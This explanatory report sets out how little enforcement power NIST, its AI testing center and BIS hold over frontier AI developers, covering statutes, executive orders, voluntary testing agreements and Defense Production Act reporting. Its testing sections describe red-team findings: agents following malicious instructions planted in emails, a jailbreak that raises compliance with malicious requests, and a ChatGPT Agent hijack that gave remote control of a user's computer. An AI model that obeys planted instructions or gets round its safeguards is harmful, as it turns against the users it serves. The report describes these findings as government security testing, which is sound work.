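# The limited enforcement powers of NIST and the Department of Commerce over advanced AI development

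## Which parts of the Commerce Department deal with AI, and what counts as enforcement power?

As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal agency whose main job is to regulate artificial intelligence, and no federal statute that requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a frontier model (a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time). Much of the government's work on such models falls to the Department of Commerce, the cabinet department for trade and industry. Its most relevant agencies are the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). NIST writes technical standards, houses the government's main AI testing office, and tests models by agreement with their developers, but it cannot compel a developer to do anything. BIS controls the export of civilian technology with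 military uses. It can compel companies to follow its rules and punish those that break them, but its authority comes from a statute about exports.

### Where an agency's powers come from

An American agency has only the powers that Congress has given it by statute, not a general authority to act for the public good. The Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), a legal guide for members of Congress, quotes the Supreme Court's description of agencies as "creatures of statute".

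The phrase comes from a 2022 case about the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which can inspect workplaces and fine employers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agency tried to make large employers require vaccination or weekly testing. The Court blocked the rule, reasoning that Congress had given the agency power over workplace hazards but not over public health in general. BIS faces the same difficulty with AI, because strong powers over one subject do not extend to related subjects.

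Department heads create many internal offices themselves, under a general law that lets them organise their department's business, according to the Congressional Research Service. Such an office can use only the powers that Congress gave to the department and that its head may lawfully delegate, so creating one gives the department no new powers. Justice Department lawyers have concluded that a president also cannot move a bureau's statutory functions from one cabinet department to another without an act of Congress. He could not, for instance, give a Commerce office the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) power to inspect factories.

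Executive orders are subject to the same limit. An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually addressed to officials. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated to him. In the leading case, the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the country's steel mills, which he issued during the Korean War to head off the effects of a strike. Justice Black wrote that presidential authority to issue the order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2001).

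A president can tell Commerce officials what to test, whom to consult and when to finish, but cannot require a private company to take the test unless Congress has already granted that power. Of the laws that grant such power, the Defense Production Act matters most for AI. This 1950 statute lets the president direct industry and collect information from it for national defence.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is typical. He assigned tasks to federal agencies, most of them due within 30 or 60 days. He asked AI companies to let the government examine certain new models for 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classes this as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing.

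Orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main AI order of his term, on 30 October 2023. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

### The six parts of enforcement power

Enforcement power is legal authority to make someone act or stop, backed by a penalty. Congress tends to grant specific enforcement powers separately, so an agency may have some without the others. Six of these powers cover most of what an AI regulator might want to do.

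1. Making binding rules. The agency writes a requirement that has the force of law for everyone within its scope. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, sets standards that every new car on sale in the country has to meet.
2. Demanding information. The agency orders a company to report events or hand over records, whether or not the company would like to. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered makers of automated driving systems to report their crashes.
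3. Inspecting. Officials go and look for themselves instead of relying on what the company sends. FDA investigators may enter a drug factory, and refusing them entry is itself an offence.
4. Requiring a licence. The activity is unlawful until the agency approves it. A drug company may not sell a new drug before FDA approval, and it is the company that has to produce the evidence of safety and effectiveness.
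5. Ordering a halt. The agency stops something already under way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, although it had earlier certified the aircraft as safe to fly.
6. Imposing penalties. The agency can fine a violator, take away its licence or refer it for prosecution. The FAA can fine an airline for skipping required maintenance.

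The National Transportation Safety Board has some pieces of enforcement power but not others. It investigates plane crashes and can subpoena records and examine wreckage, but it cannot order an airline to change anything. It makes recommendations, and the FAA decides whether to turn them into rules.

A government can pressure a company in other ways, such as publishing an unflattering test result or buying from a competitor. These may work very well, but they are not enforcement power, because the company breaks no law by refusing to comply. A voluntary standard is not enforcement power either. It is a published technical practice that anyone can ignore without penalty unless another law or a contract adopts it.

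To make a binding rule, an agency usually has to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. It publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites anyone to comment in writing. After considering the comments, it publishes a final rule with its reasons, which an affected company can challenge in court. This process, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, commonly takes a year or more. LSU Law Center's *The Delegation Problem* traces the requirement to a worry among judges that agencies could make law behind closed doors. The Act has exceptions, including one for military and foreign affairs, and Congress gave BIS a broad exemption in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind its powers. BIS often asks for comments anyway, but it can put a new export control into force on the day it publishes it.

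### The Commerce agencies that work on AI

The Secretary of Commerce oversees NIST, BIS and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which are separate bureaus with their own heads. The AI testing office is inside NIST, so its director has no authority over BIS, and BIS has no general duty to follow the office's findings.

NIST began in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It maintains the country's official measurements, from the kilogram to the second, and publishes technical guidance, notably on cybersecurity, that companies and other agencies widely use. *Super intelligence* (2017), NIST's topic page for AI, lists the agency's work in the field as research, testing, guidelines and standards, and the use of best practices. The page was first published in 2017, but its title reflects a government-wide change of vocabulary in September 2026, which also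 explains the latest name of the testing office.

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced that office as the US AI Safety Institute, which would evaluate the most advanced models and help develop standards for safety, security and testing. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) dates the announcement to 1 November 2023, two days after Biden's order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the office as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* gives the date as 3 June.

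It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI; "the Center" from here on). In September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directed the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The new name was in public use by 12 October, when CNA reported a plan to move three of the Center's senior officials to the White House. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the order applies to non-statutory documents and does not require changes to existing regulations or contracts. A president can rename offices and rewrite websites by executive order, but "artificial intelligence" remains in the statutes where Congress used it.

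The latest renaming barely changed the Center's tasks. The 2025 task list in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* matches the current one in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* nearly line for line, with "SI" in place of "AI". Under both lists, the Center signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models and helps industry write voluntary standards. The larger change came in 2025, when the Department removed "safety" from the Center's name and gave it the task of guarding against what Lutnick called burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

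No statute established the Center under any of its three names. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reported that the Center's responsibilities were not in law and that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies was legally obliged to listen to its staff. The Center is part of NIST. Lutnick's statement kept it there, and the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) describes NIST as its parent, although the same article misleadingly calls the Center an independent division of Commerce. The article, dated 8 November, also says that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reporting to that office may well change what the Center does with its findings, but it does not let the Center demand anything more of developers.

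BIS has enforcement agents as well as licensing officers. Under ECRA it issues the Export Administration Regulations, which set out what needs a licence, and for which countries and users. The regulations also treat some releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as exports to that person's country, known as "deemed exports". In June 2026, Commerce used its export-control powers to cut off access to two Anthropic models.

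NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy and manages the federal government's use of radio frequencies. Its role in AI has been to study and recommend. In July 2024 it recommended that the government not yet restrict the publication of model weights, but build up its ability to monitor the risks. It has no power to license AI models. The Department of Commerce also lists its Patent and Trademark Office among the bureaus that work on AI, but that office deals with protecting inventions.

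### Models, weights and access

Whether any of these powers could apply to a model depends on where the model is and who holds it. Developers train a model by feeding it very large amounts of text and other data while a program adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its output. For a frontier model, this takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting numbers, called weights, are stored as a large computer file, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

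Most American frontier developers keep their models' weights on servers they control and sell access to the models. The public uses a website or an app, while businesses connect their own software through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the developer's servers and returns the model's answers. The customer never receives the weights, and the developer can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the customer's account.

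A developer that publishes its weights gives up that control. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train it further, including in ways that remove its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies. NIST reports that the Center has assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. The Center didn't need an agreement with Z.ai to do that, just as NHTSA can buy a car and crash-test it without the carmaker's permission. But the weights of an unreleased American model stay on the developer's machines, and a government tester without the power to demand access or inspect sees only what the developer chooses to show.

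Which models count as "frontier models" changes as newer ones are released. Executive Order 14409 uses a narrower term, "covered frontier model", for its voluntary reviews. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order does not define the term; Trump left the definition to a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's cyber capabilities, with a deadline of 1 August 2026.

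### The agencies against the six powers

The entries below cover legal power over private developers of frontier models as of early December 2026. A "yes" for BIS applies only to exports, including deemed exports. "Disputed" marks the questions of whether BIS can require developers to report on training runs and safety tests, and whether it can halt a model's training or release inside the United States.

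| Power | NIST | The Center | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make binding rules | No | No | Yes |
| Demand information | No | No | Disputed |
| Inspect | No | No | Yes |
| Require a licence | No | No | Yes |
| Order a halt | No | No | Disputed |
| Impose penalties | No | No | Yes |

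## What can NIST require of an AI developer?

NIST has no enforcement power over developers of frontier models, because the statutes Congress wrote for NIST give instructions only to the agency. It can hold a developer only to conditions the developer has accepted, normally in a contract. Regulators, government buyers and state legislatures do have enforcement power, and they often base their own requirements on NIST's standards.

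### The wording of NIST's statutes

Congress has amended NIST's founding act of 1901 many times. In 1988 it gave the agency its present name and rewrote the act's statement of purposes. The statement in the U.S. Code describes a national laboratory that supplies measurements and helps American manufacturers compete. One of the purposes it lists is "to assist private sector initiatives to capitalize on advanced technology".

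The U.S. Code's *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2024) lists 13 functions and 32 supporting activities for NIST, none of which obliges a company to act or sets a penalty for ignoring NIST's advice. Most of the verbs describe help or research, such as "assist", "cooperate", "advise", "coordinate", and "develop". NIST may also "test, calibrate, and certify" measurement standards and measuring instruments, such as reference weights, but this authority does not cover certifying a chatbot.

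The broadest phrase in the act authorises the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to take "all actions necessary and appropriate to accomplish the purposes of this chapter". The Supreme Court seems unlikely to find authority for an AI licensing system in a statute about measurement, given that it would not let a workplace regulator use its powers to impose a vaccination rule. A government lawyer might argue that blocking the release of a dangerous model serves public safety, which the statement of purposes mentions, but Congress listed it there as one of several things that good measurement supports, alongside commerce and product reliability.

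Mark and Scher (2025) similarly argue in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how the government could lawfully restrict dangerous AI, that Congress would have to pass new legislation to allow approval rules for models in general. They rely on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance.

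Congress legislated specifically on NIST and AI in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. Congress normally imposes duties with the word "shall", and every "shall" in the resulting provisions in the U.S. Code applies to NIST, its director or the documents they produce. NIST must support the development of technical standards for trustworthy AI and take part in setting them. The director must work with other organisations on a risk management framework, which Congress expressly called voluntary. Congress also barred NIST from using the framework to require specific technology products or services.

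The director "may" also publish data sets for research and sign research contracts, among other things. In 2022, the CHIPS and Science Act added testbeds, which are controlled environments for finding out how AI systems fail and how attackers could exploit them. No company is required to put its model in one. The act also gave NIST similar work elsewhere in the U.S. Code, such as "supporting" standards for safe and trustworthy AI.

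NIST has powers to investigate building failures that Congress has not given it for AI. The National Construction Safety Team Act, passed in 2002 after the collapse of the World Trade Center, lets NIST teams investigating serious building failures enter the site and subpoena witnesses and documents. NIST sent such a team to Surfside, Florida, in 2021, after part of an apartment tower collapsed and killed 98 people. NIST cannot change building codes, but it can investigate a failure without the owner's consent.

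### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, its main product in this field, on 26 January 2023. Science|Business reported at the time that it was unclear how rigorously large technology companies would follow the framework.

The framework divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions. "Govern" covers assigning responsibility and writing policies, and "map" covers working out where the organisation will use a system and who it could harm. "Measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers deciding which risks to deal with first and how. A bank that wants a model to screen loan applications might name an executive who answers for the system, list the ways it could wrongly reject people, test it on past applications, and decide what error rate would be high enough to switch it off.

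NIST leaves that error rate to the bank. The framework sets no maximum level of risk and no test that a system has to pass, so it can be used for everything from loan screening to medical imaging, but it is hard to enforce. It advises an organisation to stop developing or deploying a system whose risks are unacceptable, but the organisation decides what is unacceptable. Two developers could therefore follow the framework conscientiously, find the same danger in similar models, and make opposite decisions about release.

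Later documents, which are also voluntary, are closer to the concerns of frontier developers. In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The profile covers 12 risks, including easier access to information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That month, and again in January 2025, the Center published draft guidance on how a developer should estimate and limit the help its model could give to someone planning an attack.

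### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Congress can make NIST standards binding, and it has done so for some standards on federal information systems. It required the Secretary of Commerce to issue standards that NIST has developed, and it made the minimum security standards "compulsory and binding". Under the text in the U.S. Code, the Secretary has six months to decide on a standard after NIST submits it, and the president can reject or change it. These requirements do not apply to national security systems.

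This law binds federal agencies and also covers systems that contractors run on their behalf. An AI developer that hosts a model for the Department of Labor, for example, has to meet the security standards for that system, but not for the separate computers where it trains its next model. The standards cover information security, such as who can log in and whether the data is safe from intruders. They do not cover whether the model would help somebody make a weapon.

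Contracts extend NIST's standards well beyond the government's own computers. The Pentagon's standard contract terms require defence contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information to follow a NIST publication on protecting it. In March 2025 one of these contractors, MORSECORP, agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had fallen short. The company had reported a compliance score of 104 out of a possible 110, and a consultant later put the true figure at minus 142. NIST's only role was to write the standard, and the Justice Department pursued the case under a fraud statute.

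An agency that buys AI could put the AI framework into its contracts in the same way. In May 2026 Representative Ted Lieu proposed a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *To require Federal agencies to use the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2026), that would make the framework compulsory for federal agencies. The bill would place no duty on developers, though agencies would probably pass some of the work on to their suppliers.

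A regulator with its own statutory powers can also copy a NIST standard into its rules. The Drug Enforcement Administration did this in 2010, when it first allowed doctors to prescribe controlled drugs electronically. Its rule requires the software used for these prescriptions to use cryptography that meets NIST standards. Software that doesn't meet them cannot lawfully be used for this purpose, although NIST has no authority over doctors, pharmacies or the companies that write their software.

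States have done the same with AI. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how state legislatures increasingly point companies to NIST's AI framework or to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a legal defence if it substantially follows NIST's generative AI profile or a comparable framework.

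California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in the same month and applies directly to frontier developers. The largest of them must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards. If a developer fails to follow its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so the state can enforce a NIST practice that a developer has promised in its framework to follow.

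NIST has some indirect influence over developers. The Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so NIST can change what a company needs to show in a Texas court by revising the profile. That influence is also subject to politics. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework.

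### The testing agreements

NIST can publish a standard on its own, but it needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. The statutes already described allow NIST to make such agreements through contracts, cooperative research agreements and "other transactions", a flexible category outside the usual procurement rules.

NIST announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Each company signed a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the Center to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Center planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart.

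A memorandum of understanding records what the parties intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the two companies' memoranda as not legally binding. If OpenAI had withheld its next model, the government could not have sued it for breach of contract.

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced a second round of agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said it had also renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson cited in Axios's *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. The agreements therefore cover five developers, but neither announcement mentions Meta, which also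 trains large models.

The purpose of the tests shifted between the two announcements. The first referred to safe and trustworthy AI and tied the tests to Biden's executive order. The second is mostly about national security and international competition, and it calls the changes companies make after a test "voluntary product improvements".

The Center gets better access than an ordinary customer. According to NIST, developers often give it versions of a model with the safeguards weakened or removed. A normal commercial model may refuse to discuss how to culture a dangerous virus, and testers learn little from the refusal about what the model could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards or stolen the weights. The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified settings, which helps when the test questions are secret. Neither announcement mentions access to training data, source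 code or the developer's internal test results.

The Center reports back to the developer and shares its work within the government. Evaluators from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that the Center convenes. The Center's tasks, listed on its NIST page, include coordinating with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

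NIST announced all five agreements without saying how confidential information would be handled or how either side can leave. Transformer reported that later in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the three newest agreements, without explanation. NIST also did not say whether those three are memoranda or binding contracts. Their legal form affects both confidentiality and exit, though general law covers some of what the announcements left out.

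A company faces no criminal penalty for withholding a model from government testers, and if it does share one, federal law protects its confidential information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential business information from public requests. A cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that federal laboratories sign with companies, would add protection because the laboratory can withhold some of the joint results for up to five years. NIST used this type of agreement in 2024 for a consortium of more than 200 organisations that it assembled to help with AI guidance.

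Developers have less protection against other regulators. When companies give NIST information for its work on cybersecurity standards for critical infrastructure, such as power grids, no federal or state agency may use that information to regulate anyone. Congress added this protection to the NIST Act in 2014 for that programme only, so it does not cover AI testing. Unless an agreement provides otherwise, nothing in the act stops the Center from passing what it learns to BIS, which has enforcement power. A cautious company lawyer might well see this as a reason to share less.

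Either party to a non-binding memorandum can stop cooperating at any time. If the newer agreements are binding contracts, their terms determine how much notice a company must give before leaving. Even then, the company would have that duty only because it signed, and a developer that never signed would have no duty to the Center.

Companies have reasons to keep testing with the Center. The government knows things about weapons and foreign hackers that no private laboratory does, and developers that take part get some benefit from that knowledge. They also avoid annoying an administration that can hurt them in other ways. Executive Order 14409 has added to that pressure without creating a legal duty.

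### What the Center has tested

According to NIST, the Center had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST did not publish a list of the evaluations. Its announcement mentions tests before release, assessments after release and other research together, so the total does not show how often the Center evaluated a model early enough to influence its launch.

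One model that the Center and the British institute clearly began testing before its release was OpenAI's o1, which was designed to reason at length before answering. They tested it jointly and published the results in December 2024, after OpenAI had released it. For the cyber part, the Center used 40 public hacking exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. The model solved 45 per cent of them, against 35 per cent for the best earlier model in the comparison. The testers called their findings preliminary and did not say whether OpenAI should have released the model.

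In September 2025 the Center published an evaluation of open-weight models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It ran them on its own servers and compared them with American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. Some tests covered agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software on a person's behalf. The testers planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read during its task, such as an email telling it to send out the user's password. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models.

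In another test, the Center used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These large differences give a business good reason to hesitate before connecting DeepSeek to its email. But the Commerce Department promoted the report as proof of American dominance in AI, so the publisher had an interest in the result.

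Neither evaluation had any legal effect. OpenAI kept selling o1, and anyone could still download DeepSeek's models. The Center's main way to exert influence in both cases was publicity, and it may have lost part of that. Transformer reported that the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June 2026.

### If a developer refuses, or the Center finds a severe flaw

Suppose a developer plans to launch a new model in three weeks and tells the Center that it has no time for a government test. The Center can ask again, offer a shorter test, or ask the White House to call the chief executive. It can also tell other agencies that the developer declined. The NIST Act does not stop it from telling the public, though an agreement might. The Center cannot require the developer to hand over the model, delay the launch or impose a fine.

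Once the model is on sale, the Center can buy access like any other customer, but this makes for a poorer test. The testers get the version with its safeguards in place, and many developers' terms of service forbid the attempts to defeat safeguards that a security tester would want to make. The developer could also close the account. If the developer published the model's weights, the Center could test the model as it did DeepSeek's, but too late to keep any harmful capability from others.

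Suppose the developer does hand over the model, and two weeks before launch the testers find that it can guide someone with little training through producing a dangerous pathogen. The Center would tell the developer privately, explain how it got the result, and offer to test a repaired version. The developer might well cooperate, as OpenAI and Anthropic have. According to NIST, both companies improved the security of their systems after the Center and the British institute found problems in them.

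OpenAI published an account of one such case in September 2025. The Center had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the model could take remote control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the Center's report.

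That case was easy, though, because the flaw threatened OpenAI's own customers and the repair was quick. Dangerous knowledge of biology may be much harder to remove from a model, and a developer might spend months on it while its competitors launched. The developer might also disagree with the testers about how much the model adds to what a determined person could learn from textbooks.

If the developer decides to go ahead, the Center cannot order it to wait, and launching on schedule breaks no rule that NIST administers. The Center may put its objection in writing and recommend a delay. It may also brief the White House, BIS and the national security agencies, some of which have powers that it lacks, and advise federal departments not to buy the model. Publishing the finding would be harder, because the details could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. If someone later used the model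 to hurt people, the victims' lawyers would want to use any written warning from the Center as evidence against the developer.

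## Can Commerce make developers report their training runs and safety tests?

Commerce can probably require at least some of these reports, but as of early December 2026 no federal rule appears to do so. The Department has compelled them once, in January 2024, when BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies building the largest models under an executive order from President Biden. Trump revoked the order a year later, before BIS had finished a rule requiring regular reports. The legal authority for the survey comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which is still in force but expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

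### Which models Biden's order covered

Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to collect information from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers adjusted in training) that perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Anyone who owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it.

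A company cannot be sure before training whether a model will fit that description. The order therefore set a provisional test, based on the amount of computing, that Commerce could change. A developer had to report a model if training it took more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Biological models tend to be much smaller than chatbots, but a small one might still help somebody design a pathogen.

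Developers can estimate the computing a run needs by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to improve it. Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

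6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The total is 20 per cent over the threshold, so the developer would have to report the run. On 50,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the training would take about ten weeks. The developer can do this arithmetic long before training starts, which is the main advantage of a computing threshold for officials who want advance notice.

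The threshold is a much poorer guide to danger. If the same developer stopped at 33 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.9 × 10²⁵, and it could avoid reporting a nearly identical model. A developer might also use better data to make a smaller model more capable while staying far below the threshold.

The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. If each of the 50,000 chips in the example had a theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the cluster would reach only half the threshold, so the developer would have to report the training run but not the cluster.

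### The 2024 survey and the proposed rule

BIS issued its survey on 26 January 2024. Within days, Commerce announced on social media that companies now had to report "vital information", especially the results of safety tests. The Institute for Law & AI's legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written later that year, reports that Commerce had still published no further details of what it required.

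More detail came on 11 September 2024, when BIS published a proposed rule to replace the one-off survey with quarterly reports. BIS's proposal set out the information that Biden's order told Commerce to collect from developers:

- current and planned training, and the measures protecting it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owns and holds the model's weights, and how they protect them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and what the developer did in response;
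- other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security.

BIS was particularly interested in red-team tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain, and whether it could find software flaws and write attacks that exploit them. It also asked about tests of whether the model could be used to influence real or virtual events, and whether it could copy or spread itself.

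Each report would cover the past quarter and any plans for the next six months. If the developer in the example planned to start training in August, it would have to say so in its report for the quarter ending in March. BIS would then send questions, and Mondaq's *US Government Proposes Reporting Requirements* gives the deadline for answers as 30 days. A company that no longer met the thresholds could stop reporting only after seven quarterly reports in a row with nothing new to add, which would take nearly two years.

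The proposal did not match the order exactly. It counted a cluster only if its machines were linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second, while the order had set the figure at 100, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024). Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* lists the 10²⁶ threshold as a trigger but no lower one for biological models. If BIS had adopted the rule in that form, a developer of a dangerous but fairly small biology model might never have had to file a quarterly report.

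BIS took comments on its proposed rule until 11 October 2024. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and a proposed rule is not binding. In a second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, Trump told White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but not BIS's power to ask for them, which has a separate source. Congress gave that power to the president in the DPA, President Obama delegated it to Commerce in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, and Commerce passed it on to BIS. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) still treated Obama's delegation as current in August 2026. BIS could therefore send another survey without a new executive order, although it seems unlikely to try unless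 the White House wants it to.

### What the Defense Production Act lets the government demand

Section 705 of the Act, printed in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, entitles the president to obtain information from "any person" by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can require reports, make people keep records, inspect their property and take sworn testimony. Section 705 therefore provides two of the six enforcement powers, the power to demand information and the power to inspect, and neither depends on an export.

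If a company ignores a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. Wilfully failing to provide required information is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The general federal sentencing statute allows a fine of up to $200,000 for a company convicted of an offence of this grade. Even that is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model, so executives would probably worry more about prison and the court order.

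The section also gives companies some protection. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish its information unless the president finds that secrecy would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces the same $10,000 fine and prison term as a company that refuses to report.

The government must also define the scope and purpose of an inquiry beforehand and confirm that no federal agency already has adequate data. A developer that shares models with the Center might argue that the government can get its answers from the Center. That argument would be weak against most of BIS's questions, because NIST did not mention access to a developer's training plans or internal test results when it announced the testing agreements.

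### Does the power cover AI developers?

BIS argued that it does, because the armed forces and their suppliers increasingly depend on AI. Manufacturers use it to make aircraft and missile launchers more manoeuvrable and to improve devices that intercept signals. The government therefore needs to know which American companies can build advanced models, whether the models are reliable enough for military use, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. BIS added that the defence industry has to prepare for adversaries who use such models to develop weapons.

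Critics, including Republican politicians, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups, said that the DPA is about producing things, not restricting them, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI finds both arguments legally dubious, and the wording of section 705 supports that view. A reporting duty does not restrict what a company may build, and the section does not mention an emergency.

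A more serious objection is that section 705 may not be meant for continuous reporting. BIS has mostly used it for "industrial base assessments", surveys of what a defence-related industry can produce, and last surveyed the American AI industry in 1994. The Institute notes that these surveys recorded an industry's condition at one moment, whereas Biden wanted information on an "ongoing basis". When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, George H. W. Bush objected even to ordinary surveys, saying that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses.

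Congress partly settled the peacetime question in 2003 by adding a sentence saying that the president's authority "includes" obtaining information for studies of the industrial base's ability to support the national defence. The sentence plainly allows surveys, and "includes" normally introduces an example rather than a complete list. It would be odd to read the amendment as narrowing a power that had existed since 1950. The section also doesn't limit the government to one-off questionnaires, since it mentions regulations, reports and record-keeping, all of which can continue for years.

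Section 705 still limits what BIS can ask. The information has to be necessary or appropriate, in the president's discretion, "to the enforcement or the administration of" the DPA. The Act is mainly a set of tools for getting the economy to supply what the country needs for its defence, so BIS has to connect its questions about AI to those tools.

Questions about training plans, computing clusters and security are fairly easy to connect to national defense, because the answers show how much the industry can produce and whether a foreign power could disrupt it. Asking how reliable a model is also makes sense if the Pentagon might depend on it.

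BIS's question about whether a model helps terrorists make biological weapons is the hardest to justify under the DPA. BIS said the answers would show whether the defence industry needed investment to counteract such dangers, and the DPA does authorise spending on industrial capacity. But BIS also wanted to ensure that developers had adequate safeguards against misuse, which sounds more like safety regulation. The government's best reply is that the DPA's definition of "national defense" covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production.

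A court would probably uphold a requirement to report on training, computing and security. It might well uphold the demand for red-team results too, because the Act gives the president broad discretion, though a developer would have a reasonable case against it. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

### Reporting a model and forbidding it

If BIS had finished its rule, the developer in the example would have had to report its August training run and answer BIS's questions, but not wait for approval. It could have started the run on schedule even if BIS found its answers alarming.

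If a later report showed that the finished model gave useful help with a biological weapon, Section 705 still would not let officials punish the developer for releasing it. They could punish the developer if it had hidden the test result.

Other parts of the DPA do let the government give orders to companies. Title I lets the president make a company put certain contracts ahead of its other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. BIS runs the system for prioritizing contracts. The Institute for Law & AI describes how a determined administration might try to build a partial licensing system out of these powers. The administration could reserve scarce chips for developers that met its safety conditions, or order the others to do less dangerous work first.

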